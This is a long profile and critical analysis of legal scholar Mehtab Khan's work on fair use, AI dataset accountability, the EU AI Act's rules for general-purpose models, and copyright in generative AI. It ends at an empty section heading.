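# Mehtab Khan: legal scholar of AI datasets, copyright and platform governance

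## From Lahore to Berkeley: fair use and open knowledge, to 2021

Mehtab Khan is an Assistant Professor of Law at Cleveland State University who works on copyright, internet platform governance and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She is known mainly for arguing that legal scrutiny should cover how developers make AI systems, especially how they collect and label data, as well as what the finished systems do.

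A training dataset is the collection of text, images or other material from which an AI model learns. Developers of large models usually gather this material by scraping, which means using a program to copy it from the web. Much of it is in copyright, and much of it shows or describes people who never agreed to its use. Some of the resulting datasets are open data, which anyone may download and reuse, often with few or no conditions.

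Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. US law has a broad exception, fair use, which judges developed in the nineteenth century and Congress wrote into the Copyright Act of 1976. As the U.S. Copyright Office's *Fair Use Index* explains, courts decide case by case, weighing four factors:

- Purpose and character of the use. Non-profit and educational copying fares better, as does "transformative" copying, which adds something new and does not replace the original.
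- Nature of the work. Copying from a technical article is easier to defend than copying from a novel.
- Amount copied. Taking a large part, or the most important part, weakens the defence, though courts have sometimes excused the copying of whole works.
- Effect on the market. Copying that displaces sales, or would do so if it became widespread, counts against the copier.

Courts have no formula for weighing these factors, so a copier often learns whether a use was fair only when a court rules. This uncertainty most affects intermediaries, also called platforms, which are services such as Google or Wikipedia that connect people who make material with people who use it. Google Books, for instance, depended on a court agreeing that Google could scan books without permission to make them searchable. Platforms have further protection for material that users upload. The "safe harbour" of the Digital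 Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 shields a host from damages if, among other conditions, it promptly removes material when a copyright owner complains.

### Education and early posts

Khan earned a BA and an LLB from the Lahore University of Management Sciences in June 2013. A scholarship from Pakistan's Higher Education Commission supported her Master of Laws at the University of California, Berkeley, which she finished in May 2014 with a certificate in law and technology. She joined the New York bar in 2015.

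Short biographies, such as Cleveland State University College of Law's *New Professor Profile*, state that Khan has practised in the United States, Malaysia and Pakistan. According to her CV, she was Intellectual Property and Internet Law Fellow at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, from January to June 2015. She assisted with *Wikimedia v. NSA*, a challenge to US government surveillance of internet traffic, and mapped laws on online harassment and spam around the world. The CV also lists her as a Legal Intern at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, during the same months. There she drafted a brief on medical privacy for the California Supreme Court and researched copyright exemptions. EFF's page on her lists copyright, fair use, privacy and censorship among her interests.

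From September 2015 to May 2016, she was an International Intern in Kuala Lumpur at what is now the Asian International Arbitration Centre, where she managed disputes over internet domain names. She then returned to Lahore and worked from August 2016 to January 2017 as an independent Law and Policy Advisor, advising public universities on intellectual property and technology transfer in a USAID-supported project. In the first half of 2017, she was adjunct faculty at her old university, where she designed and taught what she says was the first undergraduate course on internet law and policy at any law school in Pakistan.

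### The doctorate: who decides what is fair?

By August 2017 Khan was back at Berkeley, where she received a Doctor of Juridical Science degree in May 2021. Her dissertation, "The Role of Intermediaries in Shaping Fair Use", was supervised by a committee of copyright scholars Molly Shaffer Van Houweling (chair) and Pamela Samuelson and computer scientist Armando Fox. According to Cleveland State University College of Law's *Mehtab Khan*, part of the inspiration was internet users' difficulty accessing knowledge, and how Google and Wikipedia work through complicated copyright rules to make it more accessible.

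Khan studies the services that stand between copyright owners and people who copy their work, and whose decisions determine whether a teacher or student can make a fair use at all. Lawyers usually think of a fair use dispute as involving only the owner and the copier. The clearest public statement of her reasoning from her doctoral years is *Who is Facilitating Fair Use in the time of a Pandemic?*, a 2020 essay on the copyright site Infojustice, which she wrote when libraries and classrooms had closed.

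Her two main cases involve intermediaries that treated fair use in opposite ways. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library that had been lending scanned books to one reader at a time, stretched it. Authors Alliance's *Libraries, National Emergencies, and Access to Credible Information* (2021) recounts that on 24 March 2020 the Archive announced a National Emergency Library, which dropped that limit for 1.4 million books, and that four large publishers sued on 1 June. YouTube, meanwhile, was taking down recorded lectures after copyright complaints without thoroughly checking whether they were fair use, even though some students had no other way to follow a class. This was largely because a platform that leaves a disputed video up risks losing its safe harbour, while one that removes a lawful video risks little.

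Publishers also wrote their own rules. Macmillan did not object to teachers reading its books aloud online if the reading was "non-commercial". HarperCollins wanted YouTube videos to be "unlisted", so that they would not appear on the site's pages, and Scholastic asked teachers to read out a disclaimer and delete the recordings by 30 June. Khan calls this private ordering and considers it far more restrictive than fair use.

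A publisher's guidelines cannot shrink a statutory exception, and a teacher whose use is fair needs nobody's permission. Meredith Jacob, Peter Jaszi and colleagues had argued on Infojustice that spring that fair use already covers many online readings. Khan does not dispute the law, but she argues that publishers' guidelines govern in practice even if they would not hold up in court, because individual teachers cannot be sure their use is fair and cautiously follow whatever rule is written down.

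Other scholars' work supports this part of her argument. Sag's *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law* (2017) describes how safe harbours, and the private deals that platforms and rightsholders make against that legal background, have produced a working balance of copyright online that differs markedly from the one in traditional media. Some of those deals cover automatic filters such as YouTube's Content ID, so software now does part of the gatekeeping. The publishers Khan studied posted their terms where teachers could read them, but the licences examined in Tang's *Privatizing Copyright* were confidential. Tang pieced together their contents from court filings, news reports and leaked documents, and found that some remove fair use altogether.

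She recommended better training for instructors, exceptions that cover digital as well as physical classrooms, and a fair use standard that accounts for intermediaries and for people who lack affordable books or reliable internet even in ordinary times. She also wanted the flexibility introduced during the pandemic to continue afterward, though she warned against abolishing permission structures completely.

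The courts have not accepted Khan's view of lending. On 4 September 2024 a federal appeals court unanimously rejected the Internet Archive's fair use defence, as Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Upholds Decision Against Internet Archive's Book Scanning Program* (2024) reported. The ruling went beyond the emergency library to cover "controlled digital lending", the stricter practice in which a library never circulates more copies, print and digital combined, than the print copies it owns. Khan had listed that practice alongside Google Books among her examples of intermediaries facilitating fair uses. However, the Archive lent whole books, whereas Google Books shows readers snippets. According to Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case*, the court found that all four fair use factors favoured the publishers. Khan's account of how intermediaries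 control access stands up well, but the ruling is a serious defeat for her proposal that the law should widen fair use to match, at least for whole books.

### Limits of openness: traditional knowledge and hiring software

From June to September 2018, during her doctorate, Khan was a research fellow at Creative Commons, a non-profit that publishes free standard licences authors can use to let others reuse their work. She studied how those licences fit traditional knowledge, meaning the skills, cultural works and practices that indigenous communities have developed and maintained over generations. Her fair use research had treated blocked access as the problem, but here the harm came from access itself. She drafted a white paper and summarised the issues in a blog post, *Traditional Knowledge and the Commons* (2018).

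She wrote that outsiders often assume such knowledge is in the public domain by default. She traced the assumption to the colonial doctrine of discovery, which held that indigenous peoples could not own property as European settlers did, so whoever "discovered" their land and knowledge could take them. Copyright law does little to correct this assumption because it relies on an identifiable author, while a community may hold a song or design collectively and keep changing it. US law also protects only works in a fixed form, which excludes much oral tradition. Khan gave the example of a dance whose sequence varies between performances. A western performer can copy one sequence without the community having any claim over it, and any spiritual meaning the dance carried is lost.

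An open licence cannot fix this, because it grants permission under a copyright that the community may not have. Creative Commons also did not design its licences for material whose holders do not want it to circulate widely, and Khan thought it reasonable for communities to decline them in such cases. She pointed instead to Mukurtu, a content management system, and Local Contexts, a project that supplies Traditional Knowledge Labels. *Jane Anderson* (2019), Creative Commons' profile of one of the Local Contexts founders, describes labels that borrow the Creative Commons idea of attaching terms to a work's metadata but condition use on cultural consent. The labels state what the community expects of users, but where no copyright exists, they give the community little to enforce against anyone who ignores them.

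In 2019, Khan studied emotion recognition in the workplace as a fellow of Berkeley's Center for Technology, Society & Policy and its Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group. Emotion recognition software is meant to infer what people feel from signs such as their faces or voices. She interviewed companies that used AI in hiring decisions and worked on a legal framework for the technology.

At a June 2021 session summarised in ECNL's *Give a smile, get a smile!* (2021), Khan described two ways to regulate emotion recognition software. One relies on individual rights, under which a rejected applicant may object to discrimination but has to show evidence that it occurred. The other is collective, with the law requiring companies to audit matters such as how they rank people and by what standards, and to publish periodic reports that the public could use to contest their practices. The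 collective approach helps because an applicant can rarely see how the software produced a score. However, Vidushi Marda of the free expression group Article 19 argued at the session that emotion recognition rests on pseudoscience and that nobody can prove or disprove its readings. If so, an audit may show that a company applies the software consistently without showing that the software measures anything, and the case for a ban, which attendees also raised, becomes stronger than the case for disclosure.

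### "Open" (2021)

Khan soon extended her interest in open licensing to AI training data. She organised a panel on open licences for datasets for the 2020 Creative Commons summit. As a visiting researcher at Stanford in the summer of 2021, she prepared comments for Senator Ron Wyden's office on the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. In July 2021 she began a fellowship at Yale. That month the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, published her essay "Open" (in full, *Contextualizing ‘Open Data’ and AI*) in a series on the field's vocabulary.

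The first of the essay's four parts describes how developers build open datasets. They scrape "publicly available information" from social media and from sources such as Wikipedia, but what counts as public, and how much the law still protects it, depends on the country. The European Union has the General Data Protection Regulation. In the US, Illinois has a biometric data law and California has a consumer privacy law. Few countries in the Global South have equally strong rules, and some have almost none.

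Khan then turns to distribution and use, with ImageNet as her main example. ImageNet is a database of millions of labelled pictures from the web, which researchers use to train software to recognise objects and as a benchmark, a common test for comparing models. Anyone could download it under what Khan calls a "brief and somewhat vague" notice of terms. She notes that it has also been used to train systems for surveillance and military target identification. Some of its labels for people were racist, sexist or homophobic, and others, such as "wrongdoer", were judgements of character based on a face. Khan writes that ImageNet applied such labels to photographs that users uploaded, but her footnote identifies the system that did this as ImageNet Roulette, an app that used ImageNet's labels to classify selfies. The distinction helps her case, because it shows that labels people had chosen for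 one purpose reappeared in a product they did not build. She concludes that the law should clarify what dataset curators and hosting websites owe to others.

The third part, on power imbalances, centres on Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition software built on photographs scraped from the web. Clearview had sold its tools to state agencies in the United Arab Emirates, where the law discriminates against LGBTQ people. Lawsuits over the company's liability were under way in the US, but they turned on the First Amendment, and Khan doubted that they would help a person under surveillance in another country. She adds the language model GPT-3, which developers trained partly on openly available text and which tended to complete prompts containing the word "Muslim" with violence. (Her statement that OpenAI withheld GPT-3 for fear of misuse rests on a February 2019 announcement,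 which in fact concerned its predecessor, GPT-2.)

In the last part, on accountability, Khan asks dataset makers to explain why their categories exist and whom they serve, and cites a proposal that they complete "datasheets" recording how they assembled the data. She also returns to traditional knowledge. A dataset, like an open licence on a sacred song, can separate material from the people who understand it and leave them no say in its use.

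Her central claim is that openness does not by itself produce fair outcomes. Others may freely download the data, but a person who objects to being in it has no terms of use to rely on and must take legal action. That requires a statute that covers the case and the means to bring it. People who lack either are, in her phrase, "closed to meaningful action when harmed".

This is hard to fault as a claim about legal recourse, though Khan supports it by comparing legal systems and does not describe anyone who tried to contest a dataset from abroad and failed. Her examples are weaker evidence about open data itself. Clearview took its photographs from the open web, but its product is proprietary, and a person in Dubai would be no better off because the company kept its database private. ImageNet even supports an argument for openness, since outsiders could examine and criticise its labels because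 they could obtain them. Khan partly concedes this, writing that transparency about ImageNet might lead to lawsuits and independent audits in the US, but not equally in a country that lacks the legal and technical means for either. The essay also sometimes implies a sharper divide between countries than existed. American protection for biometric data varied from state to state, so many Americans had little recourse either.

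The remedies are the least developed part. A datasheet can show a regulator or a researcher who made which decision, but it doesn't give the person in the photograph anyone to sue or a court to sue in. Khan had called for clearer legal duties on curators and hosts but had not set out what those duties should be. She took up that task at Yale with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

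## Yale: responsibility for datasets and general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2023

Khan worked at Yale Law School from July 2021 to August 2023. She was a Resident Fellow at the Information Society Project, a research centre on law and new information technology. She also directed the centre's Yale/Wikimedia Initiative on Intermediaries and Information, which the Wikimedia Foundation supports. The Initiative studies how laws aimed at intermediaries affect people's access to information online, so the job continued the subject of her dissertation. The events she organised were often about AI. Her CV lists a 2021 symposium on AI governance, a series on the same subject with Georgetown and a workshop on the "Democratic Regulation of AI".

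Khan came to Yale after her summer at Stanford, where she prepared comments on the Algorithmic Accountability Act for Senator Wyden's office and worked on a paper about transparency proposals for AI. The bill would have required large companies to assess the effects of automated systems they use for important decisions, such as hiring or lending. It is one of a group of proposals, known as algorithmic accountability, to make those who build and use automated systems answerable for their effects. Khan's main project at Yale applied this idea to an earlier stage, when developers are still assembling the data.

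### A legal map of dataset-making

Her co-author, Alex Hanna, worked at Google before becoming Director of Research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. Hanna had already helped write two related papers. One of them, *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2020), argued that making a dataset is a form of engineering and should be documented to the standard engineers expect. It proposed a document for each stage: a specification of the intended uses, a design document, a diary of the implementation, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The researchers, all then at Google, presented the paper at a conference in March 2021. They considered such records necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

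The other paper, *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020), surveyed research on datasets. It drew on an early paper by Khan and Hanna for the point that a dataset raises different legal issues for its curators, researchers, copyright holders, people who appear in the data, and people outside it who are assessed using the finished system. A law that protects one of these groups may harm another.

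Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, turned this into a 79-page article for the *Ohio State Technology Law Journal*. They observed that computer scientists and social scientists were paying increasing attention to large datasets, while legal scholars had paid less and tended to treat dataset-making as part of a broader discussion of bias. The abstract lists four contributions:

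- a description of large language and image datasets, covering what kinds exist and why they matter;
- an account of the stages of dataset development, and of the "subjects", meaning the people whom each stage may harm;
- a matrix that sets the stages against the subjects;
- the basic legal issues at each stage, from collecting the data through building and testing models to distributing the data more widely.

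The matrix matters because making a dataset involves dozens of decisions, often by several organisations, and a lawyer who starts from a finished product may never see most of them. Khan uses the term "dataset accountability" to mean assigning legal and practical responsibility for those decisions.

An invented example shows how such a matrix works. A wedding photographer posts a picture of a guest on the studio's website, with the guest's name in the caption, and the picture ends up in a training dataset. The rest of the example can follow a real case. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) adopted Khan and Hanna's roles, added some of their own and audited DataComp CommonPool, a public dataset of 12.8 billion captioned images.

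During collection, a web archive copies the studio's page, and a dataset curator extracts the picture's address and caption. The photographer probably owns the copyright and so would be the only one with a copyright claim. The guest's complaint is about privacy, and its chances depend on where the guest lives, as Khan had stressed in "Open". Of the American state laws that Paullada and colleagues considered, only Illinois's required companies to notify people and get their written consent before using biometric data. The studio may also have terms of service that forbid scraping. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) counts such terms as a refusal of consent even if nobody has registered the image for copyright, though a court might not enforce them. CommonPool relied on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to disallow AI crawlers, and its download tool did not check for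 site-wide refusals added later.

At the labelling stage, CommonPool's curators ran software to locate faces so that the download tool could blur them, but Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million real faces. Users can also switch the blurring off. The curators published the position of every face the software found, which creates a new risk for the people the blurring was meant to protect, because it makes their faces easier to extract.

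The way datasets are distributed makes it harder to establish who is responsible for them. CommonPool's curators released a table of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so a curator can say that it hosts no photographs. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, a similar dataset, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the records was responsible. CommonPool's curators said they intended it for academic research, but the open licence on their table allows commercial use and gives nobody any rights in the photographs themselves. Withdrawing a dataset may not stop people from obtaining it. Duke University's collection of campus surveillance footage went offline in June 2019, but Paullada and colleagues reported the next year that people could still download copies.

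Finally, a company trains a model on the pictures and sells it to employers to screen job applicants. The person at risk is now the applicant, whom Khan and Hanna call the "model subject" and who may never have appeared in the dataset. Discrimination law may help the applicant, but it does nothing for the wedding guest, whose picture was used to train the model but who was not screened by it.

So one photograph can give several people complaints against several organisations at different times, and a law that covers only the hiring decision will miss most of them. The matrix improves on general talk of biased data because it shows where a harm arises. But it does not settle who should be liable for that harm, which is the harder question when the curator, the website and the user can each blame another. The aims stated in the article's abstract, to identify "basic legal issues" and clarify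 "dilemmas and tensions", are more modest than the duties on curators and hosts that Khan had called for in "Open". The list of roles also grows quickly in practice. Hong and colleagues needed eleven for a single dataset.

King (2023), a privacy researcher at Stanford, recommended the article as an "excellent overview" to the US Commerce Department, which was consulting on AI accountability. King cautioned that most of the accountability mechanisms it discusses came from employees of large technology companies, because they had the most access to data, and that outsiders had had little chance to test them. King also thought that dataset rules could not replace a federal privacy law. Even a right to have one's data deleted is weak when a person, like the wedding guest, must exercise it against hundreds or thousands of collectors.

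### The brief on general-purpose AI

In April 2023 Khan took part in a direct attempt to influence the AI Act, which the European Union was then negotiating. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, applied its main documentation and accountability duties to "high-risk" systems, which it defined by their use, such as screening job applicants. A general-purpose AI (GPAI) model can be adapted to many uses, so it has no single use to classify it by. Its developer would not have had those duties unless it adapted the model for a high-risk use itself.

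Gebru, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, attacked this exemption. The brief names eight experts as contacts: Gebru and Hanna of DAIR, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, the independent researcher Zeerak Talat, and Khan. The AI Now Institute, announcing it, credited all of them except Solaiman with leading the work and counted more than 50 further signatories. King was one, so the praise for Khan and Hanna's article two months later came from an ally. The brief makes five points:

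1. The law should define GPAI broadly, so that it covers more than chatbots and other language models.
2. GPAI models carry risks of their own, which nobody can effectively reduce at the application layer, the point at which someone builds a finished model into a product or uses it for a specific task.
3. Regulation should cover the whole product cycle, including the development stage, when developers collect and label data and then train and test the model.
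4. Developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer.
5. The law should not endorse narrow methods of evaluation that could become a box-ticking exercise, and people outside industry should help to choose the methods.

The fourth point concerned a compromise from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states. It would have given GPAI developers some duties but excused those whose instructions ruled out all high-risk uses, unless they had good reason to expect misuse. The brief compares this to privacy notices, which few people read and which rarely tell them how companies use their data.

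The brief links to Khan and Hanna's article under its second point, and the article's reasoning about stages appears throughout the third. The brief's best argument is that a company that builds a product on someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or find the gaps in the developer's testing, but the developer can do both. A law that puts every duty on the product's maker therefore requires work that the maker cannot do, while the developer profits from the product.

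The second point is overstated. The brief mentions models that reproduce phone numbers and medical documents from their training data, and says only changes to the model itself can address such harms. But a company using the model can filter its output, which may catch much of this material, though not all of it. Another example, facial recognition that misidentifies criminal suspects, is a specific and dangerous use of the kind the Commission's proposal was designed to cover.

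There is a good case for regulating by use. The same model can write poems and rank job applicants, and only the second use is likely to deprive anyone of a job. The employer knows the job and the applicants and can check the results, whereas the developer may not know that the employer is using its model. Use-based rules also cover crude scoring formulas that do as much damage as an advanced model, and they spare developers from paying to guard against uses that never happen. The brief concedes that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose AI model. It concludes that developers should deal with the risks in advance, but the same difficulty could equally justify waiting to regulate until the use is known.

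Which approach is better depends on the harm. Regulators can properly judge whether a hiring tool discriminates only where an employer uses it. But the wedding guest loses privacy when the curator collects the picture, and no rule about hiring tools will cover that loss. The case for regulating development is therefore strongest for data collection, in which Khan had specialised, and weaker for the broad range of social harms that the brief also lists.

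### What the AI Act requires

The EU adopted the Act in 2024 with a separate chapter on GPAI models. Developers must keep technical documentation, including an account of how they obtained and selected their training data, and show it to the regulator on request. They must give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act, broadly the most capable ones, must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

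This grants much of what the brief's third point asked for, since the duties apply however the model is later used. But the chapter regulates only model providers, a gap that is easy to see with the Khan and Hanna matrix. A group that only compiles and distributes a dataset, as CommonPool's curators did, has no duties under the chapter.

The Act followed the brief's other points only in part. The brief called for a definition wide enough to cover facial analysis and statistical models that allocate welfare benefits. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose only if its developer trained it with a very large amount of computing power and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act mostly covers facial analysis and welfare systems under its use-based rules instead. A developer can no longer use a disclaimer to avoid the GPAI duties.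 However, a provider that clearly specifies that others must not turn its AI system into a high-risk one still need not give documentation to a company that does so anyway. The brief also warned that there was no stable "state of the art" in evaluation, but the Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to follow standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art.

The brief also does not discuss open-source AI separately, in which a developer releases a model for anyone to run and modify. This is surprising because Khan has a background in open licensing and the brief's named contacts include staff of Mozilla and Hugging Face. An open-source developer may earn nothing from a model and cannot recall it after release, so the argument about developers who profit while avoiding responsibility applies poorly to them. The Act exempts open-source developers from the first two duties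 unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

The summary is the provision closest to Khan's concerns. As the law firm Shoosmiths explains, EU law allows commercial data mining unless a rights holder opts out, but rights holders have had no public record of which works developers used, so they could not tell whether developers respected their opt-outs. The Commission's template, also from July 2025, only partly fixes this. Developers must give a general description of their sources and, for scraped material, list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content, with a lighter rule for small companies. A newspaper will probably find its site on such a list, but the wedding photographer probably won't, and the guest, who doesn't own the website, may not know where to look.

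The brief shows what Khan and her colleagues thought the law should do, but it probably did not lead to these rules, and nothing in the record shows that it changed the text. According to the brief, the Council had already proposed duties for GPAI developers, and the European Parliament was reportedly considering its own. The brief calls for documentation that regulators can use, but it does not propose a public summary of training content or discuss copyright.

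The duties on GPAI developers took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved the regulation by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026), and it came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems embedded in regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Gao, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). The negotiators did not change the timetable for the GPAI duties (IP and Legal Filings, *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*). The Commission had first proposed to regulate high-risk uses and largely leave GPAI developers out, but in late 2026 it can enforce the rules for GPAI developers while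 most of the rules for high-risk uses have yet to apply.

The amendment also brings the two approaches closer together. When one company makes both a GPAI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office alone now supervises the system, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes another change, which gives companies more legal room to process personal data to detect bias. This could help the job applicant in the example but reduce the privacy of people like the wedding guest, the kind of conflict between subjects that Khan and Hanna had anticipated.

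Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a GPAI developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Gao reports that companies that build on a model can complain to the office about the developer's documentation or copyright policy. This partly addresses the access problem in the brief. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before enforcement began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. It is also unsettled how early in development the Act applies. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may cover even models that a company never releases to the public.

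The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance, so the public may not learn until then what went into some of the systems that prompted the brief.

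## Copyright and generative AI, from 2023

On 19 April 2023, Khan presented her argument about development stages at one of the U.S. Copyright Office's online listening sessions on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code in response to a prompt. The session covered literary works, including software. Khan gave the last opening statement on the second panel.

### The Copyright Office session

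Khan said the Office should examine copyright at every step in the making of an AI tool, not only whether a developer copied without permission and whether the copying was fair use. She said copyright holders were worried about outputs, but it was unclear whether they should complain to the platform hosting the tool, its developers, or whoever collected the works for the dataset. She also opposed a single rule for all creative fields, since small-scale artists, programmers, fan fiction writers and Wikipedia editors share their work on different terms. She asked the Office to look beyond generative AI, because developers of other AI systems use copyrighted works too.

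Khan did not want to leave too much responsibility with users and downstream providers, who cannot access or understand a tool's core components. Someone who asks an image generator for a kingfisher, for example, cannot tell whether the result is nearly identical to a picture in the training data. She said there is "more power and more information available at the input stages". The brief had made the same argument about general-purpose AI.

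Derek Slater, speaking for Creative Commons, also wanted to separate data collection, training and output, but he reached almost the opposite conclusion about blame. He thought that if an output is too similar to an existing work, the person who wrote the prompt is usually responsible and the toolmaker usually isn't. That seems right when a user asks for a famous character by name, but it is harsh on a user who gets a near-copy without asking for one, especially since people in the US can infringe copyright without knowing it.

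Sy Damle, counsel for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called training "quintessentially fair use". He said a language model learns statistical relationships between words, which nobody owns, and does not store the works. He added that outputs rarely copy training material. One research team had tried to make an image generator reproduce 350,000 of its training images and succeeded with 0.03% of them, or about 100, but each of those may have an owner, and the result is weak evidence about text. Cynthia Arato of the News Media Alliance replied that text generators could easily produce passages substantially similar to publishers' work. Neither offered figures for text.

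Damle also argued that licensing could not work, even collectively, because developers train large language models on nearly everything ever written. He said new costs would either prevent companies from building the tools or allow only the richest to build them. Terry Hart of the Association of American Publishers preferred licences. He accepted much of Damle's technical account but pointed out that a developer still has to reproduce the text at some point, so the copying needs a legal excuse, which fair use would supply only in some cases. In *Generative AI’s Illusory Case for Fair Use*, Charlesworth (2025) later challenged the claim that models learn only what copyright does not protect.

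The Copyright Clearance Center was already selling licences for machine learning, mostly for scientific material, so licensing was possible for some works. But Peter Routhier of the Internet Archive pointed out that training data also comes from Wikipedia, open-source software and general web pages, and that the established industries do not represent those authors. Betsy Rosenblatt of the Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fan fiction writers and other fans, said that fans mostly did not want payment. They objected that nobody had asked them, that they could not opt out and that they got no credit. A licensing scheme built for publishers would pay fans for something they had not offered to sell, which supports Khan's point about different sectors.

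Rosenblatt mainly asked the Office to keep three questions separate: whether scraping for training infringes copyright, who is responsible when an output is too similar to a protected work, and who owns what an AI system helps to produce. Separating them guards against wrongly inferring that training must be illegal because one output copied a picture. Khan also separates the stages but looks for links between them. The first two questions are linked in practice, because what a developer collects and how it trains the model affect how often the outputs copy protected works.

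Khan spoke only once more, about bias. Rosenblatt had warned that training only on public domain works, which are old, would perpetuate outdated ideas. Khan replied that a work's copyright status does not show how biased it is, since protected works also contain views about particular communities, and a model will reproduce those too.

### What image generators do to artists

Khan's concern for small-scale artists also appears in *AI Art and Its Impact on Artists* (2023), which she wrote with Harry Jiang, Lauren Brown, Jessica Cheng, Abhishek Gupta, Deja Workman, Alex Hanna, Johnathan Flowers and Timnit Gebru. According to the abstract, the harms from image generators trained on pictures and captions from the internet include reputational damage, unfair competition and plagiarism. The abstract also describes a chilling effect, with many students quitting the field, and attributes the harm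 to companies that profit from artists' work without consent or payment.

These harms require different kinds of evidence, and copyright law does not treat them alike. Plagiarism is the closest to infringement, but it mostly concerns credit, and US law gives authors few enforceable rights to credit. Edward Hasbrouck complained about this lack of rights at the April session, adding that he had no way to object if AI companies used his work to generate propaganda or defamation. His complaint is close to what the paper calls reputational damage.

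Unfair competition may be the most serious harm for a working illustrator and the hardest to address through copyright. A generator can imitate an illustrator's style and take their customers without copying any single picture. Damle had argued that he could collect Stephen King's works to learn to write in King's style without infringing anything. That is a fair statement of the law on style, but one imitator reduces an author's income much less than software that can produce thousands of imitations a day.

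The departing students are weaker evidence for the paper's complaint about consent. Some may have left because they resent companies for taking artists' work, but others may expect fewer jobs, and a generator trained only on licensed pictures would compete with them just as much. The abstract estimates that generative AI is a $48 billion industry, but that figure doesn't measure how much artists have lost.

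The paper recommends laws that force organisations to disclose their training data, and tools that help artists keep their work out of it. Disclosure would help artists who suspect copying but cannot prove it, and the EU has since required a limited version. Opt-out tools require artists to act themselves and do little about copies developers already hold. Neither remedy would compensate artists or stop a lawfully trained generator from undercutting illustrators' prices.

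Sag (2024) cites the paper for the view that generated images are not art because "art is a uniquely human endeavor". The argument about harm does not depend on this claim, because a publisher looking for a cheap book cover may buy a generated one without caring whether it is art.

### Adding development to the fair use test

Khan gave a conference talk called "Re-calibrating Fair Use" in February 2023. In September she presented a draft article, "Fair Use Considerations for Generative AI Platforms", which she posted on SSRN, an online repository for research papers. Her CV still listed the article as a work in progress after she moved to Cleveland in August 2024.

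According to the abstract, it is unclear how far platforms are liable for what their generative tools produce and hard to predict how much of the output will infringe, so courts struggle to tell how far fair use applies. Khan proposes changing the analysis so that courts consider decisions made during development when they identify the infringing conduct and determine who should be responsible for it.

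An invented case illustrates the difference. An illustrator paints a kingfisher, sells it as a greeting card and offers licences for digital copies. A data supplier scrapes twelve copies of the picture from different websites and captions each with the illustrator's name. A company trains an image generator on the supplier's dataset. A user then asks for "a watercolour kingfisher" and gets an image very close to the original, and the illustrator sues the company.

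| Factor | The usual analysis | What the development decisions add |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The company copied for profit, but to build a tool that makes new pictures | Training on the illustrator's name suggests that the company wanted imitations |
| Nature of the work | A painting is creative, which favours the illustrator | Nothing |
| Amount copied | The company copied the whole picture, though training may require that | It kept twelve copies when one might have been enough, making a near-copy more likely |
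| Market effect | Generated kingfishers may replace sales of the card | The company could have bought a licence or blocked near-copies |

Under the usual analysis, the case could go either way, depending largely on how the court describes the company's purpose. The extra evidence strengthens the illustrator's case. Such evidence would help the company if, for instance, its engineers had removed the duplicates and the names and installed a filter that failed only once. Evidence about development can also favour the industry as a whole. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* traces the use of large and diverse datasets to university researchers who found that such datasets improved models. This history could help a developer argue that it needed to copy so much.

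Most of the table's last column could already fit within the four fair use factors, since a court may ask why someone copied and whether they took more than they needed. The more radical part of Khan's proposal concerns responsibility. In the example, the supplier wrote the captions and collected the duplicates, the company failed to check them, and the user only asked for a kingfisher. Courts use rules outside fair use to decide who did the copying and who is liable for someone else's copying. Bringing these questions into the fair use analysis would let a court consider the whole chain of decisions, but could also lead it to excuse one copier because another seems more to blame.

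The abstract does not specify which development decisions should count or how much weight they should carry. It also says that companies' tools "infringe on copyrighted works on an unprecedented scale", which assumes that the copying is not fair use, since fair use does not infringe. The proposal would also make litigation harder for people with little money, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it built a model, and an illustrator would have to obtain it through the courts. The outcome of the fair use test, which already leaves copiers unsure whether their copying is legal, would become even harder to predict.

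### How courts have treated training

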